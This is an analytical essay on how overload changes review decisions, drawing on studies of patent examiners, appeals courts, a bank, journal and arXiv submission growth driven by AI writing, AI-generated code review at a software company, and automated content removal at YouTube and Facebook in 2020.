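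The timing of the rise also suggests that review time affects grant rates. An examiner's grant rate jumps when she reaches GS-14, then falls over eight years or so to about seven points below its level when she arrived. If examiners became more lenient with age or higher pay, the rate would keep rising between promotions. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners get better at building rejections as they gain experience, and that each promotion interrupts this by taking away some of the time they need.

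Lighter supervision is the most serious rival explanation. The last two promotions in the table also let an examiner sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, and they account for more than half of the total adjusted rise in grant rates. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which don't give examiners this authority. That is fair, but the adjusted rise across those earlier promotions is only five percentage points, so lighter supervision could still explain part of the effect.

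### The rejections that take longest

An examiner with too little time is likely to give up the slowest rejections first, and those are rejections for obviousness. Suppose someone applies for a patent on an umbrella with a torch in its handle. To reject it as not new, the examiner needs one earlier document that describes such an umbrella. To reject it as obvious, she might have to find an umbrella with a hollow handle and a walking stick with a built-in torch, then explain why an ordinary designer would have combined them.

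Obviousness accounts for about 45% of the grounds on which examiners reject applications, and this share falls by 4.4 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections for lack of novelty, which also require a search, fall less consistently. Rejections because the invention isn't useful or isn't a type of thing that can be patented don't fall at all. If examiners were only responding to freedom from supervision, they would have less reason to cut back so selectively.

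The evidence on how much examiners search is weaker. Examiners found 55% of the prior art listed in the average granted patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share falls by four percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman call this share a crude measure of effort. It covers only successful applications and depends on how much the applicants chose to disclose.

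### How bad the extra patents were

A higher grant rate would do no harm if junior examiners had been rejecting good applications, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether owners later paid to keep their patents in force. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 24% less likely to be renewed at four years than those granted at GS-7, and 47% less likely at eight. They reason that if examiners grant more patents and the average quality falls, the additional patents must be worse than average.

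These falls are too large for the additional patents alone to explain. If the grant rate rises from about 54% at GS-7 to 73% at GS-14, roughly a quarter of the patents at GS-14 are additional ones. Even if their owners abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would fall by only about a quarter. Almost all of them would have to lapse to produce the four-year fall, and the eight-year fall is larger than they could produce. Something else that changes over an examiner's career must also lower renewals, so renewals are a poor guide to how bad the additional patents were. Owners may also let a valid patent lapse because the invention makes no money.

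Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, used drug patents for a better test. Drug companies usually file the same application at the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards but spends considerably more on each review. If the US office grants a patent and the European office refuses the same application, the US patent is more likely to be invalid. The European office also makes mistakes, but its decisions don't depend on when a US examiner was promoted.

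The study separates primary drug patents, which cover the active ingredient, from secondary patents, which cover features such as a new dosage or a slow-release version. Examiners can check a new molecule fairly quickly because they have good tools for searching chemical structures and clear rules about which differences count. Deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more judgment. Cutting examination time should therefore harm the review of secondary patents more.

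The share of secondary patents whose twins the European office accepted was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after the US examiner's promotion than in the year before. The 95% range for this estimate is roughly 6 to 14 points, and the lower end is easier to believe because one promotion adds only a few grants per hundred applications. For primary patents, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance.

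The acceptance rate was flat before promotion, fell immediately afterwards and gradually returned to its earlier level towards the end of the year. Examiners may need some months to learn to work within a shorter allotment. Even so, the secondary patents that GS-14 examiners granted had an acceptance rate at the European office about ten points lower than those from GS-11 examiners, after adjustment for experience. This gap would be hard to explain if every examiner had fully recovered after each promotion.

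Two further checks support the idea that time was the cause. The fall was smaller when the European office had acted first and the US examiner might have had its search report to use. In February 2010, the US office also gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. European acceptance of secondary patents then rose, while acceptance of primary patents didn't change. Supervision and pay can't explain that rise, because examiners didn't need a promotion to get the extra hours.

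Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's secondary drug applications would cost about $20 million and save about $32 million in later lawsuits, though the savings could be as low as $4 million. Generic drugs would also reach the market sooner, which they estimated would benefit buyers by $3.9 billion in today's money. However, lower profits might discourage some new drugs, and economists disagree about how many. Like the insurer that refuses claims unread, the patent office decides how much checking to do but bears only a small part of the cost of its mistakes.

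### An office that can't give a final refusal

The Patent Office also has a reason to grant patents that is unrelated to how long examiners spend on each application. A rejected applicant can file again any number of times, so only a grant reliably closes the case. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, reported a backlog of more than 600,000 applications, close to 40% of them repeat filings. In the earlier example of the insurer, this kind of rework could make denial take more work than approval.

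If half of rejected applicants file again and every filing has a 60% chance of success, each invention needs 1.25 examinations on average. Raising the chance of success to 70% lowers the average to 1.18 and saves the office about 6% of its work. If only a tenth of rejected applicants file again, the same change saves about 1%. An overloaded office therefore saves the most work by being lenient in fields where rejected applicants often file again.

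Frakes and Wasserman tested this prediction on 4.7 million applications over about twenty years. They compared grant rates before and after a period when the office's resources fell behind its workload. The treatment group was fields where applicants often refile, such as software and medical instruments, and the control group was fields where they seldom do. Subtracting the change in the control group removes anything that affected all fields equally, such as a general decline in the quality of applications. When resources were short, grant rates in the treatment group rose relative to the control group.

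This comparison would be misleading if applications in software and medicine improved over the same years for other reasons. But unlike the promotion study, it compares groups of examiners who were all short of time, so the difference between the fields suggests that an organisation may favour approval partly to avoid seeing the same case again.

### Appeals courts under a flood of other cases

In US federal courts, the losing side in a civil lawsuit can appeal to a regional court called a circuit. In 2002, after the Justice Department sped up its own immigration appeals, tens of thousands of people facing deportation took their cases to the circuit courts. Most of the cases went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in each of these two circuits and changed much less in the others.

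Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used the surge in immigration appeals to test whether busy appeals courts overturn fewer decisions, as some judges had suggested for decades. Earlier evidence was weak because falling reversal rates could also mean that more people were bringing hopeless appeals. Huang avoided this problem by looking only at civil appeals, such as contract and copyright disputes. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the circuit courts, so the surge couldn't have changed how trial courts handled civil cases. If civil reversals changed, the most likely reason was that the appeals courts had less time for them.

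Before the surge, the share of civil appeals ending in a full or partial reversal averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, it had fallen by about four percentage points in both, while rates in the other circuits stayed roughly level. So of every thousand people who brought a civil appeal in these two circuits, about 40 who would previously have won something lost instead.

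Another event in the Second Circuit gave a similar result. Between 1996 and 1998, five of its thirteen judgeships fell vacant while the Senate delayed replacements. The caseload didn't cause this shortage, but it left judges with less time per case. Reversals dropped, then recovered sharply once four new judges arrived in 1998.

Huang considers several other explanations:

- The mix of civil cases might have changed. But the number of civil appeals moved smoothly, and the fall remains if the sample includes only cases where both sides had lawyers and the federal government wasn't a party.
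- New judges might have had different politics. But the Second Circuit's bench shifted towards Democratic appointees both when the vacancies opened and when they were filled, and reversals fell the first time and rose the second.
- The attacks of September 2001 might have disrupted the courts. But reversals also fell in the Ninth Circuit, on the other side of the country, and didn't fall in the Third, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

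A fourth possibility, which is harder to dismiss, is that busy courts might have postponed their difficult cases, which are more likely to end in reversal. The reversal rate also falls when appeals are grouped by filing date, which counts against this explanation, but some difficult cases may still have been open when the data ended in 2005. The study also rests on only two flooded courts. The drop and recovery during the vacancies make a coincidence less likely in the Second Circuit, but there is no similar check for the Ninth.

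Huang's data don't identify individual judges, so they can't show how the change came about. Judge Ruggero Aldisert had warned that some courts would affirm when they should reverse, because a reversal requires a researched opinion that takes time to write. Judge Patricia Wald had observed that judges under pressure dispose of too many cases by ruling that the appellant failed to raise a point properly at trial. Staff may also have passed less information to the judges. Any of these could have happened without a judge consciously lowering her standards.

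Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean more mistakes, either. An appeals court's main advantage over the trial judge is more time to think, so when it loses that time, it has less reason to trust its own view over the judge's. Huang points out that forcing an overloaded court to reverse as often as before could introduce errors instead of correcting them. By the same reasoning, a busy reviewer in the theoretical models decides a case without another check. This reasoning would justify some of the fall in reversals, though the study can't show how much.

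Litigants don't seem to have noticed that an appellant's chances had dropped by about a third, since civil appeals kept arriving at much the same rate. Published opinions may not have revealed the change either, because a court can cite the same rule for overturning a trial judge while deferring more to the judge in practice. The Second Circuit began to allow more deference on one kind of question during the surge. But Huang thinks it implausible that formal rules explain the earlier drop and recovery, since they would have had to change sharply in both directions within two years. An agency that checked its reviewers only by reading their written reasons could miss a similar drift.

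### A bank whose standards drifted

Patent examiners get less time per case by rule, and appeals judges get less because of a surge in cases, but staff in a bank's lending office can shorten the work themselves. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) studied a consumer-lending centre at a British bank, where employees responded to heavy workloads by spending less time on each order. In Oliva and Sterman's model, which was fitted to the centre, a temporary staff shortage could permanently lower standards because people came to treat the hurried pace as normal.

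The ten-reviewer desk shows how this could happen. At ten minutes a case, it can decide 60 cases an hour. If 66 arrive each hour and the reviewers keep up by spending nine minutes on each, no backlog appears. A manager who plans staffing from recent output then concludes that ten reviewers can handle 66 cases an hour. When arrivals drop back to 60, he may decide that one reviewer is spare and move her elsewhere. The remaining nine then have to keep working at nine minutes a case to avoid a backlog.

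A lasting backlog would at least have warned him that the desk needed help. If reviewers handle the overload by reviewing less carefully, the usual statistics on waits and output look healthy, and the harm appears later as rework or lost customers. The gradual decline in care is then hard to reverse, because somebody would have to argue for more staff at a desk that seems to be keeping up.

Unlike the patent and court studies, Oliva and Sterman's study combined data from one workplace with a simulation, so its conclusion that standards fall permanently depends partly on how they modelled the staff's behaviour. It is also more about the quality of service than about whether decisions lean towards approval or refusal. A hurried loan officer could approve a bad loan or turn away a good customer, and a shorter review does not in itself favour either mistake.

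### The outcome that needs the least justification

Having less time for each case helped patent applicants but hurt appellants. In both places, time pressure moved decisions towards the outcome that needs less justification. A patent examiner must give reasons for a rejection but can grant without any, and an appeals judge who reverses has to explain what the trial court got wrong, while one who affirms can often do so in a short order.

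Emergency departments seem to fit this pattern too. Handel found that doctors admitted more patients when they were busy, possibly because a doctor has to be fairly sure that nothing dangerous is wrong before sending a patient home, but can admit the patient and leave the ward to find out. Admission uses more of the hospital's resources, so the easier outcome for the person deciding can use more of the organisation's resources. Handel's comparison is weaker evidence than the patent studies because busy nights may also bring sicker patients.

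Primary drug patents are the clearest exception. Their applicants have the same presumption of validity, and their examiners lose the same share of their hours, yet the quality of the patents hardly changed. So reviewers shift toward the easier outcome only if the harder one takes more time than they have, and examiners can apparently finish the search on a new molecule even with fewer hours. The comparison of promotions included only 162 such patents, so it could have missed a small effect.

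The bank is a different kind of exception. Staff cut the time they spent, but Oliva and Sterman's account gives no reason to expect more approvals or more refusals. If both outcomes need about the same paperwork, time pressure may increase wrong approvals and wrong refusals without favouring either. In that case, a stable approval rate wouldn't show an operator that hurried reviewers are still deciding well.

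The patent studies also leave open whether reviewers favour the easier outcome to save time on the current case or to avoid work later. Granting a patent does both, because it takes less justification and prevents repeat filings. Similarly, an appeals court that affirms writes less and usually ends the dispute, while a reversal often leads to further proceedings and perhaps another appeal. To separate these motives, researchers would need a system in which the easiest outcome to issue creates the most work later. One example is an agency that can refuse a benefit with a form letter but must then hear the appeal, so that refusals save caseworkers time but add work for appeals staff.

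If overloaded reviewers favour the decision that needs less justification, changing which decision requires reasons would change the effect of overload. A patent office whose examiners had to explain every grant, but could refuse without giving reasons, would presumably refuse more applications when it was busy. Software that drafts a plausible rejection in seconds could have a similar effect without any change in the law, because it removes most of the extra work that made rejecting harder than granting. Hurried examiners might then stop leaning towards approval, and might start leaning towards rejection if the software drafted only rejections.

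## Measured growth in what AI sends to reviewers

Growth in submissions is evidence of overload only if reviewing capacity hasn't grown as fast, and few organisations publish both figures. The fullest records so far come from a management journal, a preprint server and a software company. When submissions grew, the journal recruited editors, the server limited how much each person could submit, and the company automated more of its checking.

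### A journal that recruited 35 more editors

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to Organization Science, a management journal that all four edit. As editors, they could analyse rejected manuscripts and reviewers' reports, which outsiders rarely see. Their data cover 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026.

The journal received 42% more manuscripts between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the earlier period, so the rise since its release may be larger than 42%. Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, says in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* that editors at other journals had sensed the same trend but had no hard evidence of its extent.

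The journal responded by increasing its deputy editors, who screen new manuscripts, from 6 to 11, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. The number of manuscripts per deputy editor and per reviewer stayed roughly level, and the number per senior editor fell. In queueing terms, utilization didn't rise even though arrivals did. But all these editors are volunteers, and some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, or about one every working day. Other journals that do the same will recruit from the same pool of academics.

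Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth to AI, because manuscripts with little or no AI writing became less common while every other kind increased. But the same pattern could appear if researchers took up AI while submissions grew for another reason. Suppose a journal goes from 100 submissions a month, all written without AI, to 142, of which 60 are written without AI and 82 with it. Researchers might have submitted 40 of those 82 anyway and only changed how they wrote them. The other 42 might exist because of AI, or because the field has more researchers, who also use it.

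A comparison of business schools is more persuasive. After a ranking based on 24 prestigious journals appeared in 2005, some schools began publishing much more in those journals, which suggests that they reward staff for the number of such papers. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published equally often before the ranking but responded less to it. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions rose by about one extra manuscript per school per year, and all of the extra growth was in manuscripts with signs of AI writing. This fits the idea that AI lets people submit more when they have a reason to. The effect is smaller and statistically weaker when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded, and a school's response to the 2005 ranking is only a rough guide to how it pays and promotes people now.

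### Manuscripts by AI score

Gartenberg and colleagues estimated AI use with Pangram, a commercial detector that scores a text from 0% (entirely human) to 100% (entirely AI). In an independent test they cite, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. Almost all the journal's abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human, which is a useful check on the detector.

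Mid-range scores are harder to interpret. The study scored abstracts, which are so short that Pangram's score mixes the likelihood that the author used AI with an estimate of how much. Gartenberg and colleagues also ran the detector on 230 full manuscripts and found that many with low-scoring abstracts had a lot of AI writing in later sections. The scores are therefore better for comparing large groups of papers than for judging individual ones. They also don't measure the use of AI for analysis or coding.

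The outcomes since ChatGPT's release differ sharply between the groups:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Timing probably explains some of the gap in the last column. In the top group, about a third of the manuscripts that went to reviewers had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 6% in the lowest group, presumably because more of them were recent. Among reviewed manuscripts with a decision, editors invited revisions for 15% in the top group and 23% in the lowest. That gap is much narrower than the one at the first screening, where deputy and senior editors reject most of the heavily AI-written work.

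Manuscripts with scores above 30% made up 25% of submissions, 18% of those that went to reviewers and 11% of the invitations to revise. Editors handled about 22 of these manuscripts for every one they invited to revise, compared with eight for the other manuscripts. Automatically rejecting everything above 30% would have cut arrivals by a quarter, but it would also have rejected 55 manuscripts that editors thought worth revising. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose such a rule because authors would learn to get round it. They suggest considering fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review, a form of the toll in Naor's model.

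AI may not be making these manuscripts worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI score and rejection was no longer statistically significant. One explanation is that authors with weaker papers use AI more. In that case, banning AI writing would remove a warning sign without improving the papers.

### Reviews that AI helped to write

By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reviews also contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reports on the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. The AI-written reports discussed theory more and data less, and they were much harder to read. They weren't detectably shorter, with both kinds averaging about 1,100 words, so an editor who tracked only the number and length of reviews would have missed these differences.

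The amount of AI in a manuscript's reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected it. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignored the AI-written reports and relied on the other reviewer or on their own reading. If so, some manuscripts with two reports had only one that the editor used, and the editor had to do the rest of the reviewing.

The number of manuscripts per reviewer at this journal didn't rise, so a heavier load there doesn't seem to explain these reviews. Many reviewers also review for other journals, where their load may have grown. Others may have found a quicker way to do unpaid work.

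### Limits on each submitter at arXiv

Researchers use arXiv, the largest preprint server, to publish papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,700 fewer than it did.

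AI is probably the main reason for the difference, but it may not explain all of it. According to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a Chinese news report, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years. More people now do research on AI, so some of those papers would have arrived even if no author had used AI to write.

Reviewing capacity is harder to see at arXiv than at Organization Science, because the published figures don't include moderators' hours. The 40,363 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every hundred papers. CERN Courier, a physics magazine, reports that the share of papers arXiv rejects has risen, and that the number it holds for a closer look has risen even faster. Moderators' work can therefore grow much faster than submissions. If submissions double and the share held goes from 10% to 20%, the number of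 held papers quadruples.

IT之家 cites arXiv's Thomas Dietterich, who says that a small number of authors send many poor papers and that good papers wait days or weeks longer as a result. This delay undermines arXiv's purpose, which is to let researchers publish quickly. It also works as a temporary refusal, since nobody can read a paper there until it clears moderation.

arXiv tried two narrower measures before limiting everyone. According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field since 21 January 2026. Before that, an email address at a reputable institution was enough. The technology news site 404 Media describes a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain proof that they never checked the AI's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user.

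Such proof is rare. The Next Web cites research which found that 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one invented reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The rate rose tenfold, but if the latest rate held at arXiv, only about 150 papers a month would contain an invented reference. A section chair must also confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, so enforcement takes time that moderators are already short of. The threat of a ban may still make many more authors check their references.

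On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a general limit of two submissions a month per person, with at most three under moderation at once. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators could single out people well above it. AI has made that limit uncertain, and Boboris describes the new rule as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

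Submissions rose again in the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September, slightly above the average monthly growth of the previous two years. The total doesn't show that the limit reduced submissions, but one month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen further without it.

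Two features of the rule probably explain this. It counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns submitting. The limit is also well above what most people write. About 21,000 people using their full allowance could produce October's total. If growth comes from many researchers who each submit one more paper a year, a limit aimed at the most prolific won't stop it.

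The limit may still help moderators, because the papers it blocks are probably worse than average. It also discourages authors from splitting one study into several papers, which IT之家 lists among the causes of the growth. However, authors may write longer papers instead, as Naito expected when he proposed per-person limits.

### Conferences, and a paper returned unread

Large AI conferences have the same problem, but they must finish reviewing by a fixed deadline. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, put submissions at more than 10,000 per major conference. Gartenberg and colleagues report that NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 75% more in 2025 than in 2023. Growth in the field must account for part of that increase, as it does at arXiv. Kim and colleagues want authors to rate the reviews they receive and reviewers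 to earn formal credit. This would give reviewers a reason to be careful but wouldn't reduce the number of submissions.

Another response is to have software write additional reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and committee members from a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. But 49% thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The survey is therefore better evidence that people like AI reviews than that these reviews reduce reviewers' work. A committee member who gets an extra report has more to read, and saves time only by doing less of her own checking.

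Some journals have begun to refuse papers that they can't review. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes how a journal returned his group's paper on bioinformatics software without sending it to reviewers. The journal explained that submissions had risen dramatically over a few months, that its reviewing capacity hadn't kept pace, and that it was trying to expand that capacity. This was an automatic denial, and the journal openly gave capacity as the reason. Most authors whose papers are rejected quickly can't tell whether the editor thought the paper was weak or had nobody to review it.

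The letter doesn't mention AI. Turner blames the ease of producing papers with AI, which is plausible given the trends elsewhere, but he doesn't name the journal or give its numbers. He also reports reviewing 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months while declining more requests than ever. Declining is sensible for an overworked scientist, but each time he does, an editor has to look for another reviewer.

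Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, whose editors then have to assess it from scratch. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for manuscripts that Organization Science had rejected and found 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones in other journals, against 0.8% of those with little or no AI. The first figure represents only about eight papers, and most of the rejected manuscripts may still be under review somewhere. Still, some journals do accept papers of this kind, which gives authors a reason to keep submitting them.

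### Twice as many pull requests per developer

Software companies can measure review more precisely than journals can, because their systems record who looked at each change and when. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged.

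They roughly succeeded. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because the company logged each developer's use of its main AI tools, He and colleagues could compare developers before and after they adopted AI without relying on a detector. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by about 46%, much less than the raw doubling. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

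Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more developers were contributing code. The number of reviewers also grew by 50%, so the load per reviewer doubled because of the higher output per developer.

He and colleagues report what share of pull requests got each kind of review. Combining those shares with the growth in volume gives approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

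| | Before the growth | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with a written comment grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. So each person's capacity for detailed review seems to have been fixed, and nearly all of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

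A reviewer may silently approve a change after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, and the company's records don't show how long she spent on it. But the median reviewer gave twice as many silent approvals as before, while the number of comments she wrote stayed level. If she had kept reading everything with the same care, her comments would probably have increased too.

### Waits that recovered because fewer changes joined the queue

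Reviewers also took longer over AI-written changes. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so reviewers seem to have needed more time to understand them. The labelled pull requests may also have been more complicated, which would make them take longer whoever wrote them.

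The company's overall waiting times were misleading. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first code to completion, and this figure fell in 2026. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the growth to 114 at its peak, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because a smaller share of changes went through the slow human review queue. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

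### What reverts can miss

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One reading is that the company used to review too much. If people stop examining a third of the code and nothing obvious breaks, perhaps that third never needed human review, or the AI reviewers catch the same mistakes.

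A flat revert rate is weak evidence that code quality has held steady, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it. Suppose four changes in a hundred contain a serious fault and developers notice half of them, so they revert two. If the number of faulty changes doubles to eight, but developers no longer read the code and notice only a quarter of them, they still revert two. Reverts also miss code that works but is hard to maintain. The merge rate is weak evidence too, because it would stay high if reviewers became more lenient.

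For the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer opened 2.6 times as many pull requests that fix bugs, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. That would raise fixes from about 14% of pull requests to 20%. Developers may have used AI to clear old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise and count.

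To separate these explanations, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week or two after an AI-written change. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base, but their likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by about as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. This is evidence against a wave of immediate repairs, but it can't rule out faults that appear after a month or that a colleague fixes.

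The study therefore supports the prediction that overloaded reviewers check less, but casts doubt on the stronger claim that quality collapses soon afterward. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also chose a company with generous AI budgets and many new code repositories. Adopting AI had little measurable effect on output in the company's older code, where an undetected mistake might be harder to find.

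### Poor work and usable work

A filter helps only when the extra submissions are worthless, not when there are simply too many worth reviewing. At Organization Science, much of the AI-written work was poor, and editors could reject most of it after a short look. Without the manuscripts that scored above 30%, submissions would have been close to their level before the 42% rise. Better initial screening, by editors or software, could therefore reduce that journal's load considerably.

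At the software company, most of the extra work was good enough to merge, at least by the available measures. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, so rejecting AI work would have meant rejecting nearly everything. Screening for faults could save reviewers some time, but code that passes still needs someone who understands what it does. The company's target rewarded merging, and its remaining options were to hire reviewers, slow its developers down or accept less human review.

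Turner's paper shows that an editor without reviewers can't tell which kind of submission she has. The journal was short of reviewers and refused a paper that nobody had evaluated, since a journal loses little when it turns away one more paper. The software company was also short of reviewers, but it had promised to double its output, and it merged code that no person had reviewed.

### Costs that counts leave out

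None of these records measures how much effort each review takes. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a commentary by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on a panel of industry managers. It describes offices where employees use AI to produce reports on subjects they don't know well, then send them to an expert for a "sanity check". A plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to produce, and the expert needs hours to correct it.

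Tate and Yang say that a report's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. They don't explain where the figures come from, so this is an impression, not a measurement. But it points to extra work for reviewers that a count of reports would miss. Suppose a report once took eight hours to write and two to review, and now takes half an hour to write and four hours to review. The organisation saves more than half of its total labour, but the expert can review only half as many reports in the same time, so she is overloaded even if the number of reports stays the same.

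Experts told Tate and Yang's panel that they sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up, so their review is sometimes only nominal. The organisations in the discussion also reported burnout and high turnover among these experts. Unlike He and colleagues' data, these accounts can't show how common the problem is, and people who join a panel on AI may have stronger views than their colleagues.

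Turnover can reduce review capacity without changing the number of reviewers. Tate and Yang warn that when experts leave, organisations may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and sign off work faster. A company that measured capacity by headcount or approvals per hour would record no loss, or even an improvement. Organisations that hire fewer juniors because AI can do their work also train fewer people who could later replace the experts.

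## Content moderation when reviewers went home in 2020

A queue can also overload when reviewers stop working while cases keep arriving. This happened to the large social media platforms in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic closed their moderation offices. Nearly 15,000 contractors at 20 sites reviewed posts for Facebook until 16 March, according to the NZ Herald. Facebook then put them on paid leave, because the work exposed people's private accounts and could traumatise reviewers, who would have less support at home. YouTube lost some of the roughly 10,000 people who filtered its videos, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

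Both companies publish quarterly counts of what they remove, but they are less open about their review capacity. In August 2020, a reporter asked whether human review at Facebook had fallen by half or by a third. Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for enforcing its rules, said he had no exact numbers, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). The size of the overload is therefore unknown, though the two companies' responses to it are well documented.

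### YouTube removed videos that nobody had checked

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and people usually decided what to do with them. In a normal quarter, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, the company saw two options: limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle and miss more harmful videos, or let the software remove flagged videos unchecked and lose harmless ones too.

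When its reviewers went home in 2020, YouTube chose automatic denial, letting its systems remove some videos without human review. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

| | October–December 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
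| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 24,000 | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |

The figure of 6.1 million comes from Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million for the same quarter, so removals roughly doubled by either figure.

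The choice of baseline matters more. YouTube removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Compared with that quarter, when its reviewers were all at work, removals rose only 27%.

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to half, which is better evidence that accuracy fell. If the extra removals had been as accurate as the earlier ones, that share should have stayed about the same.

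The number of wrong removals is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, but the true number of mistakes could be many times that. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 5.7 million. This is probably far too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals led to an appeal. In the earlier example of the insurer, refusing every claim unread saved staff time unless at least a third of claimants appealed. YouTube's appeal rate was far below that, so automatic removal probably saved its reviewers a lot of work, even though it assigned extra staff to appeals.

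YouTube also limited the harm that wrongful removals did to creators. In its March notice, it promised not to issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. YouTube also warned that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search results or recommendations. This default falls between approval and denial, because the video stays online but few people find it.

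In September 2020, YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines weren't as precise as people.

### Facebook removed more of some things and less of others

Facebook tried to protect its most important queues. On 18 March, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that employees would take over posts about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism from contractors, and that more people would work on suicide prevention. He expected other posts to get less attention, according to the transcript from Facebook (2020). The company warned users that it would not review some of their reports.

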